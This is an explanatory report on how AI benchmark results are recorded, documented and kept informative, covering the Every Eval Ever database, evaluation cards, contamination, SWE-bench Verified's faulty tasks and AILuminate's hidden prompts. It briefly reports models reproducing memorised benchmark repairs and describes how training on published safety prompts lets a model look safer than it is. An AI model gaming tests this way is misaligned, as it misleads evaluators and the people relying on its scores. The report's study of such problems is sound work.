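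Every record file gets a random identifier (a UUID). The designers chose this over an identifier derived from the model, benchmark and settings because no fixed list of settings is sure to distinguish one run from another, so two different runs could have ended up with the same identifier. Random identifiers keep repeated and conflicting results visible, but analysts must find duplicates themselves because identical runs get different identifiers. If one result enters the database from both a paper and a leaderboard, an average that includes both copies counts it twice. The software that generates identifiers can also fail. EvalEval lists a fault, since closed, that gave results from two different science benchmarks the same filename.

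Nobody may rewrite a record after the maintainers accept it, because earlier analyses may depend on it. To correct a typing error, a contributor adds a new record, and the two records link to each other. If the original data were faulty, the maintainers keep the record but mark it as retracted and give a reason. When the schema changes, old records remain valid under the schema version their contributors used.

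Batzner and colleagues illustrate the process with a hypothetical dispute. An agent's developers object to a score from a public leaderboard because the leaderboard used an outdated harness. The maintainers keep the score, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new run. They don't rule on which run is correct. The process was still a proposal when the paper appeared, since no one had yet disputed a record.

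The core maintainers review contributions and have the final say on contested decisions. Contributors can become maintainers after several contributions, if the community accepts them. A change that would break existing records starts with a public proposal, which volunteer experts discuss. The maintainers then try to reach consensus. If they fail, they decide by majority and record the dissent.

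### What the database holds

By 4 May 2026, the database held about 230,000 results in 31 reporting formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The model and benchmark counts are probably too high. The list of most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" (610 runs) and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" (604 runs). IBM Research notes that many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones. The largest entry in the benchmark list is a data feed from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines scores from many benchmarks with prices and response times.

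Around 71 percent of the results came through alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and 12 percent came from Hugging Face. The database is therefore largely a collection of scores that other people had already published, and it has the same gaps as their reporting.

Batzner and colleagues estimate that running all these tests again would cost between $4,000 and $370,000. Their middle estimate is about $221,000, or $0.96 per result, assuming 1,000 short questions per benchmark and a second model to grade the answers. Testing agents and models that reason at length would cost far more. But the database saves this money only when a stored result can replace a new run, which is often impossible if the score was recorded without its settings.

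The more complete records allow comparisons that a score alone would not. The table shows results for agents and lists the harness that ran each model as agent software.

| Benchmark | Agent software | Model | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CocoaBench | Codex | GPT-5.4 | 45.1% | $111 |
| CocoaBench | OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 45.1% | $166 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | $87 |
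| CORE-Bench Hard | CORE-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | $169 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | $332 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | CORE-Agent | Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | $412 |

A table that listed only models and scores would leave out cost and the agent software used with each model. On CocoaBench, a deployer could pay 50% more for the same accuracy. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Code scored 35.6 points higher than CORE-Agent with one model and 8.9 points lower with the other.

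Item-level data also let researchers estimate how hard each question is. Batzner and colleagues did this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its simplest form assumes that a model with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). The chance is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty and 73 percent when ability is one unit higher. They fitted this formula to three benchmarks, including 198 science questions answered by 69 models and 63 word puzzles attempted by 46 models. The puzzles appeared harder and more varied, which suggests that they will distinguish between strong models for longer. But the researchers fitted each benchmark separately, with different groups of models, so the comparison between benchmarks is rough because one unit of difficulty may not mean the same thing on each.

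### Running old tests again

Batzner and colleagues also used the format to see whether they could reproduce published results. They ran three open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM benchmarks. They converted both HELM's official results and their own to the common format, matched the questions by hash, and counted how often the two scores for a question were the same. They found matching questions for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. Agreement was generally high, and most of the large gaps had identifiable causes.

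The three combinations that could not be compared all involved one benchmark, in which the model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product. Both sets of results had 1,000 questions numbered the same way, but they had no questions in common. HELM uses a fixed random seed to pick questions from a large table, which should give the same selection every time. A newer version of pandas, a data-processing library, had put the table's rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different rows. If the researchers had matched questions by number, they would have compared answers to 1,000 pairs of unrelated questions without any warning.

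Pythia's results on a reasoning benchmark differed for another reason. The official run, which used an online service, recorded empty answers that all scored zero. The new run, on local software, produced real answers and earned some points. The common format showed the empty answers but not their cause, which the researchers found in HELM's own files. The model had begun each answer with a line break, which HELM was set to treat as the end of the answer, so the software cut off everything after it.

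On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92 percent of scores agreed for all three models. Chance is a good explanation for the disagreements, because the test deliberately uses a high temperature. If a model has probability p of getting a question right, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², the chance that both are right or both are wrong. If p is 4 percent, they agree 92.3 percent of the time. This calculation is approximate, because the official files kept one answer per question and the new run kept five.

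Some smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia, and the researchers could not explain them. The numerical precision, the model version or the serving software could each have been responsible, but the records were not detailed enough to show which. Testers who adopt a common format should therefore keep their original logs as well, since the researchers could explain the empty answers only by using HELM's logs.

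### Whether to accept incomplete records

Every Eval Ever requires few fields, and contributors often fill in little else. The inference platform is missing or marked unknown in 98 percent of rows. Some of these gaps are legitimate, because a tester who runs a model locally should name an inference engine instead. But other settings are often missing too. Only 23 percent of rows give the temperature, on an average that weights each of the 31 formats equally.

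Making more fields mandatory would make records more complete. Testers know the settings on the day of the run but may not be able to recover them a year later, so the best time to require them is at submission. Contributors also have little reason to look up an answer if they can skip the field. Some participants in the schema review want stricter rules, including requirements to state whether a model ran locally or through a service and to link to the model's weights where these are public. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canadian government guidance from ISED, also says evaluators should specify the configuration they tested.

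The designers reply that strict rules would exclude most existing results. Someone who copies a score from a 2023 paper can't supply a temperature that the paper omits. Mandatory fields can also fill up with meaningless entries. The harness's name and version became mandatory between versions 0.2.0 and 0.2.2, and reviewers then asked the project to document the use of "unknown" for both when neither is available.

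Analysts can also filter an open database. If 20 of its 1,000 records are complete, an analyst who needs complete records can select those 20, which are all that a strict database would have contained. Strict rules are therefore better only if they lead people to record more. Jan Batzner, who co-leads the project, told IBM Research that "once the community sets a new standard, reporting practices shift." That may be true of future tests, but a new standard can't change what old papers reported.

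Whether settings are required should probably depend on where a result comes from. The schema already distinguishes direct runs from copied scores, and it requires some fields only in certain cases. For example, a score on a continuous scale must come with the scale's minimum and maximum. The maintainers could likewise require the settings for direct runs while still accepting incomplete records of copied scores. They would need an exception for sensitive information, since the Canadian guidance also advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse or undermine a test. A "withheld" entry, separate from "unknown", would at least let readers know that the evaluator has those details.

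### Who else uses the format

Hugging Face launched Community Evals in the same month as Every Eval Ever. It displays scores on the pages where people download models and collects them into leaderboards. Anyone can propose a score for any model, and a badge shows whether it came from the model's author, the community or an independent check. A score needs only a benchmark, a task and a value, which is even less than Every Eval Ever requires. The model's author can hide results on the model's page, whereas nobody can delete a record from Every Eval Ever. InfoQ (2026) described the early reactions to Community Evals as few but largely positive.

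EvalEval's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to link the two. A converter turns a full record into Hugging Face's shorter form and adds a link back to the original, so a reader who sees a score on a model's page can look up the settings used. Before submitting a score, the converter checks whether the page already has one for the same benchmark and flags any conflict. A person must approve the submission. The converter supports four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K. Community Evals has also continued to grow. Rogge (2026), in *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, tested six open models on an engineering benchmark from Google that Community Evals supports.

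Drupal, an open-source project that makes software for building websites, is an example of adoption outside AI research. Four of its AI projects were developing separate ways to test AI features. In May 2026, Drupal contributors proposed dividing the work into five layers, from test cases at the bottom to collections for particular purposes at the top, and using Every Eval Ever for the layer that holds results. Drupal's *The portable JSON Schemas* documents the separate formats for test cases and grading rules. In Drupal's discussion, a contributor argued for those formats by showing why automatic checks were needed, using a test case that misspelled "expected_facts" as "expecteed_facts".

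The contributors first planned to put Drupal's own data in a new top-level field, but the schema doesn't allow one. Drupal's *Cross-project result envelope tracking* explains that they moved the data into the schema's free-form slots for extra details. Other organisations can still read the standard fields, but their software can't interpret Drupal's additions. A trial conversion worked from start to finish, but the converters for the individual projects were still unfinished. For the work to count as complete, Drupal requires each converter to come with a sample record and one browser to be able to read every project's results without project-specific code.

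Government testers have also taken an interest. In September 2026, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) presented work by the British institute and the coalition. These are promising signs, but most of the data in May came from copying published scores, which does not require the original evaluators to adopt the format.

New adopters should expect the schema to change. Version 0.2.2 was current in July 2026, when the review listed 79 open comments and none resolved. The schema doesn't distinguish a score on one part of a benchmark from an average over all parts. A multilingual benchmark can have an entry for each language and another for the average, and a program that averages every entry will count each language twice. The schema is also designed for tests of a single model. If a hospital's chatbot sends simple questions to a cheap model and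 hard ones to an expensive model, the record has no proper place for the second. The maintainers plan to add one when they make the schema more modular. Until then, the hospital would have to describe the second model in the free-form details.

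## Documenting evaluations so that others can judge them

A hospital manager can learn from a good evaluation record how a laboratory tested a model on 200 appointment questions and whether the laboratory is independent of the developer. The manager still needs to know whether the questions tested knowledge of the booking rules or the ability to help a confused patient, and what the test left out, such as cancellations or patients who write in Polish. Somebody has to document this purpose and these limits, which are the same for every run of the test.

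### Model cards, datasheets and their successors

Researchers first proposed standard documentation for models and datasets. Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe a model, its intended uses and its performance. Datasheets, from Gebru and colleagues, describe how a dataset was built and what it was meant for. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model card template doesn't tie each claimed capability to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric. A datasheet covers the test questions but not what happened when someone ran them on a model.

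Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers and found three kinds of complaint about evaluation reports: readers can't repeat the evaluation, can't find or understand the results, or have no way to challenge them. Their format, the EvalCard, covers one model. It lists the languages tested and gives a benchmark, metric, score and prompting method for each capability, followed by safety results and outside risk assessments. They also want developers to name a team that answers challenges and to publish its deadlines.

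They then tried to fill in the card for three models from public documents.

| Model | Capability benchmarks | Metric found for | Safety results | Outside risk assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct | 9 | 9 | One average over six datasets | None found |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 11 | 5 | None found | None found |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 13 | 0 | None found | None found |

Even for OLMo, a very open model, they often had to look up the metric in other papers. The exercise also exposed a weakness in the card. When they couldn't tell how testers had prompted Qwen or Gemini, they entered the score under "alternative prompting", which wrongly suggests that the prompting method was known.

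*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) sets out 27 questions for documenting a test, covering who made it and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and how far users can rely on it. Some answers are mandatory and others only recommended. One factsheet can serve for every model evaluated with the test, which saves work, but it can't show how a particular tester ran the test.

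The sample sheet for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, warns that the test cases are public and that the benchmark is unsuitable for judging whether code is secure or well documented. A company choosing a coding assistant would find that more useful than a more precise score. But the sample sheets also show how easily errors get in. The size field for HumanEval is blank, although the limitations field mentions 164 problems. The sheet for MT-Bench, a conversation test, lists a fixed set of 80 questions but classifies the test as a continuously updated arena, which seems to describe Chatbot Arena, a related ranking.

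### One score and its path

Evaluation Cards, a website the EvalEval Coalition released in June 2026, joins the run records in Every Eval Ever to descriptions of benchmarks and models. It is a separate project from EvalCards. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) began with a systematic review that narrowed 748 candidate papers to 52, published between 2020 and 2025. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations and classified them independently, with high agreement.

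The team grouped the recommendations by stage: designing, preparing, running and maintaining the test, and publishing the results. The website covers only what can usually be seen in published documents, so it omits steps such as pilot runs. The team also interviewed practitioners, mostly in North America. The abstract gives their number as 10, but the main text gives it as 12, and the list of participants has 12 entries.

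Leaderboards usually show a model, a benchmark name and a score. Evaluation Cards replaces the benchmark name with a path of up to five levels. Reuel and colleagues illustrate it with GPT-5's score of 99.4 percent on "MATH".

| Level | Meaning | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection of benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
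| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced math |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

Without the path, a reader might think GPT-5 had solved nearly all 12,500 problems in the original MATH dataset, when the score comes from a much smaller subset. The path also shows which other scores it can be compared with. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7 percent at LLM Stats to 98.9 percent at Artificial Analysis. The paper gives Artificial Analysis's figure as 98.9 percent in one place and 99.4 percent in another, without explaining why. The lower figure may be an average over several settings.

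A HELM record for GPT-4o shows how the software builds a path. The record contains the model's scores on five benchmarks and their mean, 0.634. The software separates these numbers, labels the mean as a summary and keeps it out of overall rankings. It then matches "openai/gpt-4o-2024-11-20" to GPT-4o, storing the date as a variant, and files the MMLU-Pro score of 0.713 with other organisations' MMLU-Pro results. HELM calls its metric "COT correct" because the model reasons in writing before it answers. The software keeps this metric separate from plain accuracy because the two may not be comparable.

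### How the four signals work

Evaluation Cards computes four signals to help readers judge a result.

**Reproducibility** indicates whether the record has the basic settings for running the test again. In June, these were the temperature and maximum reply length, plus the harness, plan and limits for agents. If pop(f, r) is 1 when result r has field f and 0 when it doesn't, the flag is

G(r) = 1 − the product of pop(f, r) over all required fields.

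A record with a temperature but no maximum length gets 1 − (1 × 0) = 1, so the site flags it. The site does not flag a record with both, even if it omits the prompt, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that anyone could repeat the test.

By November 2026, the EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* had replaced this list with eight items, including the harness version and the part of the test set used. Some items apply only to agents or to models that reason at length, and the software skips them unless the record shows that the run was of that kind. Testers therefore face fewer checks if they don't report that an agent was involved.

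**Completeness** measures how fully the benchmark is documented, including its goals, limitations and scores. The software gives each of 28 fields a value between 0 and 1 and takes the average. A field with two of its four parts filled gets 0.5. A benchmark with 20 full fields, two half-full ones and six empty ones scores 21/28, or 75 percent.

**Provenance**, which has no numerical score, shows whether the developer or another party reported the result, whether others also reported one, and which risks the benchmark relates to.

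**Comparability** applies when there are at least two scores for the same model, benchmark path and metric. The site flags them if

(highest score − lowest score) / (range of the scale) > 0.05.

For GPT-5 on MATH-500, the difference is (98.9 − 84.7) / 100 = 0.142, well over the threshold. The software makes this comparison between one party's different settings and between different parties.

The fixed threshold doesn't adjust for the number of questions. Suppose two laboratories give the same model the same 30 questions with the same settings, and the model's inconsistency adds a variance of 0.06 per question. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.06 / 30), or 6.3 points, so the site would flag the pair about four times in ten by chance. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is 0.8 points, so a four-point gap would almost certainly be real, but the site wouldn't flag it.

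Readers can see the signals in a research view, which lists each missing setting, or in the default summary view, which uses plain sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Neither view gives a grade. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good test, when it shows only that someone filled in the fields.

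### What the audit counted

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with results from 30 organisations. The abstract gives the number of results as 101,843, but the main text gives 101,955. The second figure is probably correct, since the EvalEval Coalition repeats it in its guide to the June data. Each of the four main findings has a different denominator.

| Finding | Share | What the share is of |
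|---|---|---|
| At least one basic reproducibility field is missing | 96.5% (48,698) | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark path and metric |
| Typical completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% (median) | 28 fields, for each of 635 benchmarks |
| Only one party reported a result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Scores differ by more than the threshold | 51.9% (94) | 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric |

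The 96.5 percent describes what a user of the database can see. The testers may have published settings that whoever copied the scores left out. The same doubt applies to Reuel and colleagues' conclusion that developers document their tests less well than outsiders do. For 180 pairs that both had reported, outsiders' entries had 16.6 percent of the basic fields on average and developers' entries had none. Dhar and colleagues offer some support for this conclusion, because they searched the original documents and found no metric or prompting method for any of Gemini's scores. But they found nearly everything for OLMo, so a blank in a database can mean either that nobody disclosed the setting or that nobody copied it.

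The completeness figure is easier to misread, because it mainly reflects how many benchmarks had an automatically generated description. The median of 10.7 percent means three filled fields out of 28. On GPT-5's page, the 64 benchmarks with such a description average 93 percent, or 26 fields, while the rest average 11 percent. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks in the audit had one, so the median falls among those without. If the software generated descriptions for another 110 or so, the median would probably jump to about 93 percent, even if the benchmarks' creators wrote nothing.

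The divergence figure covers only 181 groups, less than 0.4 percent of all combinations. The paper also gives a much lower figure, 7.2 percent, for the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporting party. Most of those pairs apparently had no metric on which the software could compare the parties.

It is also unclear what counts as a party. The formula compares types of evaluator, so two independent laboratories would count as one party, but the paper's examples compare individual organisations. For MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the text reports six models with diverging scores, while a screenshot of the website shows 82 out of 172. Anyone quoting the 51.9 percent should add that it describes a small group of results that several organisations happened to report, and is not an estimate of how often evaluators disagree in general.

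By November, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* showed 134,652 combinations, of which 78 percent lacked at least one setup item. Divergence between parties was 21 percent. The collection had grown and the reproducibility test had changed since June, so these figures do not necessarily show rapid progress. For example, a record can now satisfy the decoding item with any one of several settings, whereas the old rules required the temperature.

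### Forms for regulators

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to three measures and provides a form to help with the first.

The *Model Documentation Form* marks who may receive each piece of information. Model providers give some of it to downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model, without waiting for a request. The EU's AI Office and national authorities receive their part only when the AI Office asks, and must keep it confidential. The form covers the model's design, size, training data and the energy used in training. It also covers the source, size and main characteristics of testing data, but has no field for benchmark scores, prompts or run settings. Most of the testing data details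 go only to the authorities, so a software company building a hospital's chatbot on the model wouldn't receive them.

The AI Act separately requires a description of evaluation strategies and results for models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones with a large potential impact. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which applies only to these models, covers their evaluation.

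| Information | Evaluation Cards | EvalCards | Eval Factsheets | EU form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Results, with their benchmark and model | One model's results | One test | One model |
| Purpose of the test | Yes | Name of the capability | Yes | No |
| Scores | Yes | Yes | Baselines only | No |
| Settings of a particular run | Yes | Prompting only | No, only the standard procedure | No |
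| Who ran the test | Yes | For outside risk assessments | No, only who created it | No |
| Known limits of the test | Yes | Through an optional link | Yes | No |
| Source and size of test data | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for authorities |
| Computation and energy used in training | No | No | No | Yes, for authorities |

A developer that has completed the EU form can reuse little more than the model's name and the types of input and output in the other three. Evaluation Cards and Eval Factsheets overlap most, so a benchmark's creator could describe its purpose, data and limits once and use the text in both.

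### Why people leave fields empty

Filling in a documentation form takes effort, and the benefit goes mostly to readers. Shimorina and Belz (2022), who created a datasheet for experiments in which people judge the output of language software, say that completing it takes substantial effort. Reuel and colleagues say that new forms make developers repeat what they have already written in model or system cards, and that such forms have rarely caught on.

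Commercial secrecy may explain some of the gaps, but researchers who publish their methods leave out important details too. In *ReproEvalCard*, Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) checked 55 papers about systems that combine a language model with other processing steps. Of these, 75 percent lacked information about how the researchers controlled randomness, and 61 percent lacked records of the intermediate steps. A program can log both while the test runs, so disclosing them should take little extra work.

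Software can fill 26 of the fields in Evaluation Cards, but one field, which shows whether a model or benchmark is still in active use, depends entirely on voluntary entries. In June, that field was empty for all 635 benchmarks. The site was new, so this is only weak evidence that people would refuse to fill it in.

A tester can reduce the work by letting the harness log everything it can and writing only the rest by hand. For the appointment test, the harness would record the model version, the temperature and the 200 questions. The laboratory might then add: "This test covers written booking requests in English. It does not cover cancellations, phone calls or medical questions. Two hospital receptionists wrote the answer key." Writing those sentences would take minutes, and no program could reliably reconstruct them later.

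### What automatic extraction gets wrong

Existing benchmarks often have papers and web pages but no standard description. Auto-BenchmarkCards, the tool that supplies Evaluation Cards, collects these sources, has a language model write a description, and checks its statements against the sources. The check can catch invented facts, but it doesn't detect omissions. If a paper warns that a benchmark is English-only and that its answers have leaked, a description that mentions only the language limitation would pass. The limitations field would count as filled, so omitting the leak wouldn't lower the completeness score.

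Matching names is another source of error. Reuel and colleagues sampled 200 model names, 200 metric names and 200 benchmark names, and found that the software correctly matched 98.3, 86.7 and 77.4 percent of them, respectively. If the errors were independent, all three names would be right only about 66 percent of the time (0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774). The actual share could be higher, because common names may be easier to match and appear in more results. It could also fall as new data arrive, because the team developed its matching rules on the same collection it sampled.

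When the software treats one benchmark as two, it doesn't count it as reported by several parties, which inflates the 98.2 percent. When it merges two benchmarks or models, it can show a disagreement that doesn't exist. For instance, the site listed two MMLU-Pro scores for "Llama 3.2", 20.9 percent from Hugging Face and 61.8 percent from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. The software also deliberately merges some compressed versions of a model with the original, although compression can lower scores.

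The team also used a language model to sort benchmarks into subjects by name alone. It put JudgeBench, which tests how well models grade answers, under law, and PathMCQA, a pathology quiz, under common sense. People reviewed the list and changed 17 entries. Any remaining mistakes affect the audit's comparison between subjects, which found that reporting by the developer alone was more common for agent benchmarks (15.1 percent) than for safety benchmarks (0.8 percent).

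Extraction is still better than leaving most benchmarks undescribed, if readers can check it. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* commits the project to leaving unpublished scores blank instead of estimating them, and to linking every record to a way of correcting it. The database also keeps the original names beside the matched ones. Before relying on a divergence flag, a reader should check that the records behind it refer to the same model, test and metric.

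## Keeping open tests informative

Even a well-documented benchmark can give inflated scores if a model has trained on its items (contamination). Publishing a test makes this more likely, because developers may train on the items deliberately or collect them by accident with other text from the internet. But if the creators keep the items secret, nobody else can reuse them or find mistakes in them.

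### How much a leak adds to a score

Suppose a model's true accuracy on a test is 60 percent, and 20 percent of the questions have leaked into its training data. If it always gets the leaked questions right and answers the others at its usual rate, its score is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, or 68 percent.

If a model has a true accuracy of a and answers every leaked question correctly, a leaked share of c adds c(1 − a) to its score. When 20 percent of the questions have leaked, a model with a true accuracy of 60 percent gains 8 points and scores 68 percent, while one with a true accuracy of 90 percent gains only 2 points. Contamination therefore helps weak models more than strong ones, and it can reverse a ranking. A model with a true accuracy of 65 percent that had never seen the questions would score three points below the contaminated 60 percent model, despite being five points better. The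 inflation is smaller if the contaminated model remembers only some of what it saw. If it got 80 percent of the leaked questions right, it would score 64 percent.

Testers can't tell from the score alone how much of it comes from leaks, but they can write new questions of the same kind and keep them private. Suppose the model scores 68 percent on 1,000 public questions and 60 percent on 1,000 private ones. The standard error of the difference is

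√(0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000) = 0.0214, or 2.1 points.

The 8-point gap is about 3.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one of 5,000 comparisons. With only 100 private questions, the same gap would be 1.6 standard errors, and chance could reasonably explain it.

But the new questions might just be harder. Testers can guard against this by writing all the questions at once and choosing at random which half to publish. If the public test already exists, they can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before the test came out. If that model also scores 8 points lower on the new questions, the gap is probably due to difficulty, not a leak.

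### What averages hide

Open data lets outsiders check the test as well as the model. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should normally publish every question, response and score alongside the average. It introduces OpenEval, a public repository with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. OpenEval groups responses by question and stores each with its exact input, settings and scores, whereas Every Eval Ever organises its records by test run.

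This structure makes it easy to calculate a question's discrimination, which is the correlation between models' scores on that question and their scores on the rest of the test. Strong models should get a good question right more often than weak ones. If the answer key is wrong, strong models may lose the point by choosing the correct option while some weak models gain it by guessing, so the correlation can be negative. Among 567 MMLU questions answered by 66 models, one had a discrimination of 0.84, while others were near zero or below it. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of weak questions, but some remained despite expert review. Low discrimination is a reason to reread a question, but it doesn't prove that the question is faulty, because a question that every model gets right can't separate them either.

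A fault can also affect a whole test. One of the bAbI tasks, a set of short reasoning puzzles, is supposed to measure deduction. In a typical puzzle, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model has to work out what Emily fears. The OpenEval researchers grouped about 1,000 of these puzzles by which models tended to get them right. In one group every answer was "sheep", and in another nearly every answer was "wolf". If the puzzles measured only deduction, the animal in the answer wouldn't matter. Some models apparently favoured certain animals, perhaps because people are often afraid of wolves, but the average score doesn't show this.

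Publishing all this data could make contamination worse. The OpenEval paper responds that developers can use a public list of test items to filter their training data, and that outsiders can use the responses to investigate suspected leaks. But filtering only works if developers are willing to do it. The paper's other suggestions, which include verified access and delayed publication, seem more reliable.

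Testers can also publish part of the data. Researchers can calculate discrimination from a table showing which models got which numbered items right, and the operator of a private test could release that table without revealing any questions. Outsiders could then point out suspicious items, though the operator would have to read them to find out what was wrong. With only the table, outsiders would have missed the pattern in the bAbI puzzles, which they could explain only by knowing the answers.

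### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, shows both the benefits and the risks of openness. Each task gives a model a real bug report and the code from before the repair. The model writes a fix, and hidden checks test whether it works. The tasks come from 12 public Python projects, so the original repairs are also public. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026.

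OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent). Some checks required details that were missing from the bug report. One imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair failed if it used another name for the function. Other checks covered bugs that the task didn't describe.

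If no model could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left only 2.7 percentage points for improvement. A model that had memorized the original repair had an advantage because it might reproduce the required function name.

OpenAI also found signs that models were relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, though memory may not explain all of them. Those tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best published score had risen over the previous six months. On one task, the checks required a certain setting, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the release in which the project had added it.

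OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the solutions and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check for hints in the strongest cases. OpenAI didn't report what share of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so its evidence shows that leaks occurred but not how many points they added to the models' scores.

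The researchers could find the faulty checks only because they had access to them. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, which showed fewer and milder leaks under the same questioning, and wants more tests that experts write privately. SWE-bench Pro has problems too, since its public files expose later versions of the code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still describes the older test but labels it "Flawed".

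### AILuminate's hidden half

The case for withholding test items is strongest when the test measures dangerous capabilities. A test of whether a model can break into a computer system may include working solutions that an attacker could use. Publishing the prompts would also let a developer train a model to refuse those exact requests but still answer similar ones, which would make the model look safer than it is.

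AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, combines public and hidden prompts. It covers 12 kinds of hazard and has 24,000 prompts per language, half for practice and half for the official test. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons split them into the two sets. At launch, MLCommons released a tenth of the practice set under an open licence and offered the rest on request.

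Comparing the two sets can also reveal overfitting, which is when a model does better on practice prompts than on similar ones it hasn't seen. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 1.0 percent of the 12,000 practice prompts and 1.5 percent of the 12,000 official ones. The difference is about 3.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation if MLCommons split the prompts at random. The comparison works only if the same software grades both sets, but MLCommons provides an open grader for practice and uses a private one for the official test.

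The private grader is a group of AI models that label answers as safe or unsafe. AILuminate then compares the chatbot's number of unsafe answers with a reference system's. If the reference system gave 240 unsafe answers to 12,000 prompts, a chatbot with 100 would earn "Very Good" because it had fewer than half as many. One with 300 would earn "Good", one with 400 "Fair" and one with 800 "Poor". "Excellent" requires a rate below 0.1 percent, or fewer than 12 unsafe answers to the 12,000 prompts. Because most grades are relative, an unchanged chatbot's grade could fall if MLCommons adopted a safer reference system.

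Developers can also practise online with the private grader. MLCommons' *Technical Users* says that the practice test uses a random selection of about half of the full prompt set. It forbids developers from publishing the results under the MLCommons name, which stops a company from advertising a practice score as an official one. But if the selection includes official prompts, a developer who practises often could gradually tune its model to the official test.

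By mid-2026, MLCommons had published safety results in English and French. It describes the Chinese version as ready in some places and as still in development in others. It also had a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The draft covers text and images, and MLCommons publishes its results without naming the models. The main safety test covers only single exchanges, so it can't detect a chatbot that becomes unsafe over a long conversation.

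### Tests that neither side can copy

A hidden test may not stay hidden from the developer whose model it assesses. When testers use a model through the developer's online service, the developer's computers receive every prompt. The developer can promise not to keep the prompts, but testers can't easily verify this. Testers could run the model on their own machines instead, but the developer would then have to hand over the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and risk losing valuable intellectual property.

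Google is trying a technical solution. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial that ran a confidential test on a model inside a sealed computing environment. Cryptographic checks are meant to assure the evaluator that Google can't see the prompts, and to assure Google that the evaluator can't see the weights. The trial used a Gemini Flash Lite model, and the partners included MLCommons and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. This approach could be especially useful for government cybersecurity tests. However, the environment runs in Google's cloud, so evaluators have to trust the hardware and software that keep each side's data hidden from the other.

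Hosted testing is simpler for a model that anyone can download, because the test's operator can run the model on its own computers without the test items ever leaving them.

| Arrangement | Who can read the items | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Everyone | Items can enter training data | MMLU |
| On request | Approved applicants | One careless recipient can leak them | Full AILuminate practice set |
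| Open practice set, hidden official set | Everyone for practice, the operator for the official set | Developers' computers may receive the official items during testing | AILuminate |
| Hosted testing | Only the operator | Outsiders can't find faulty items | Google's trial |

Hiding test items from developers also hides them from outsiders who might find errors. If the "get_annotation" task had been in a hosted test, outsiders would have seen only that many good models failed it. An operator that keeps items secret should therefore pay independent reviewers to read them under a confidentiality agreement.

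### When the best models all score the same

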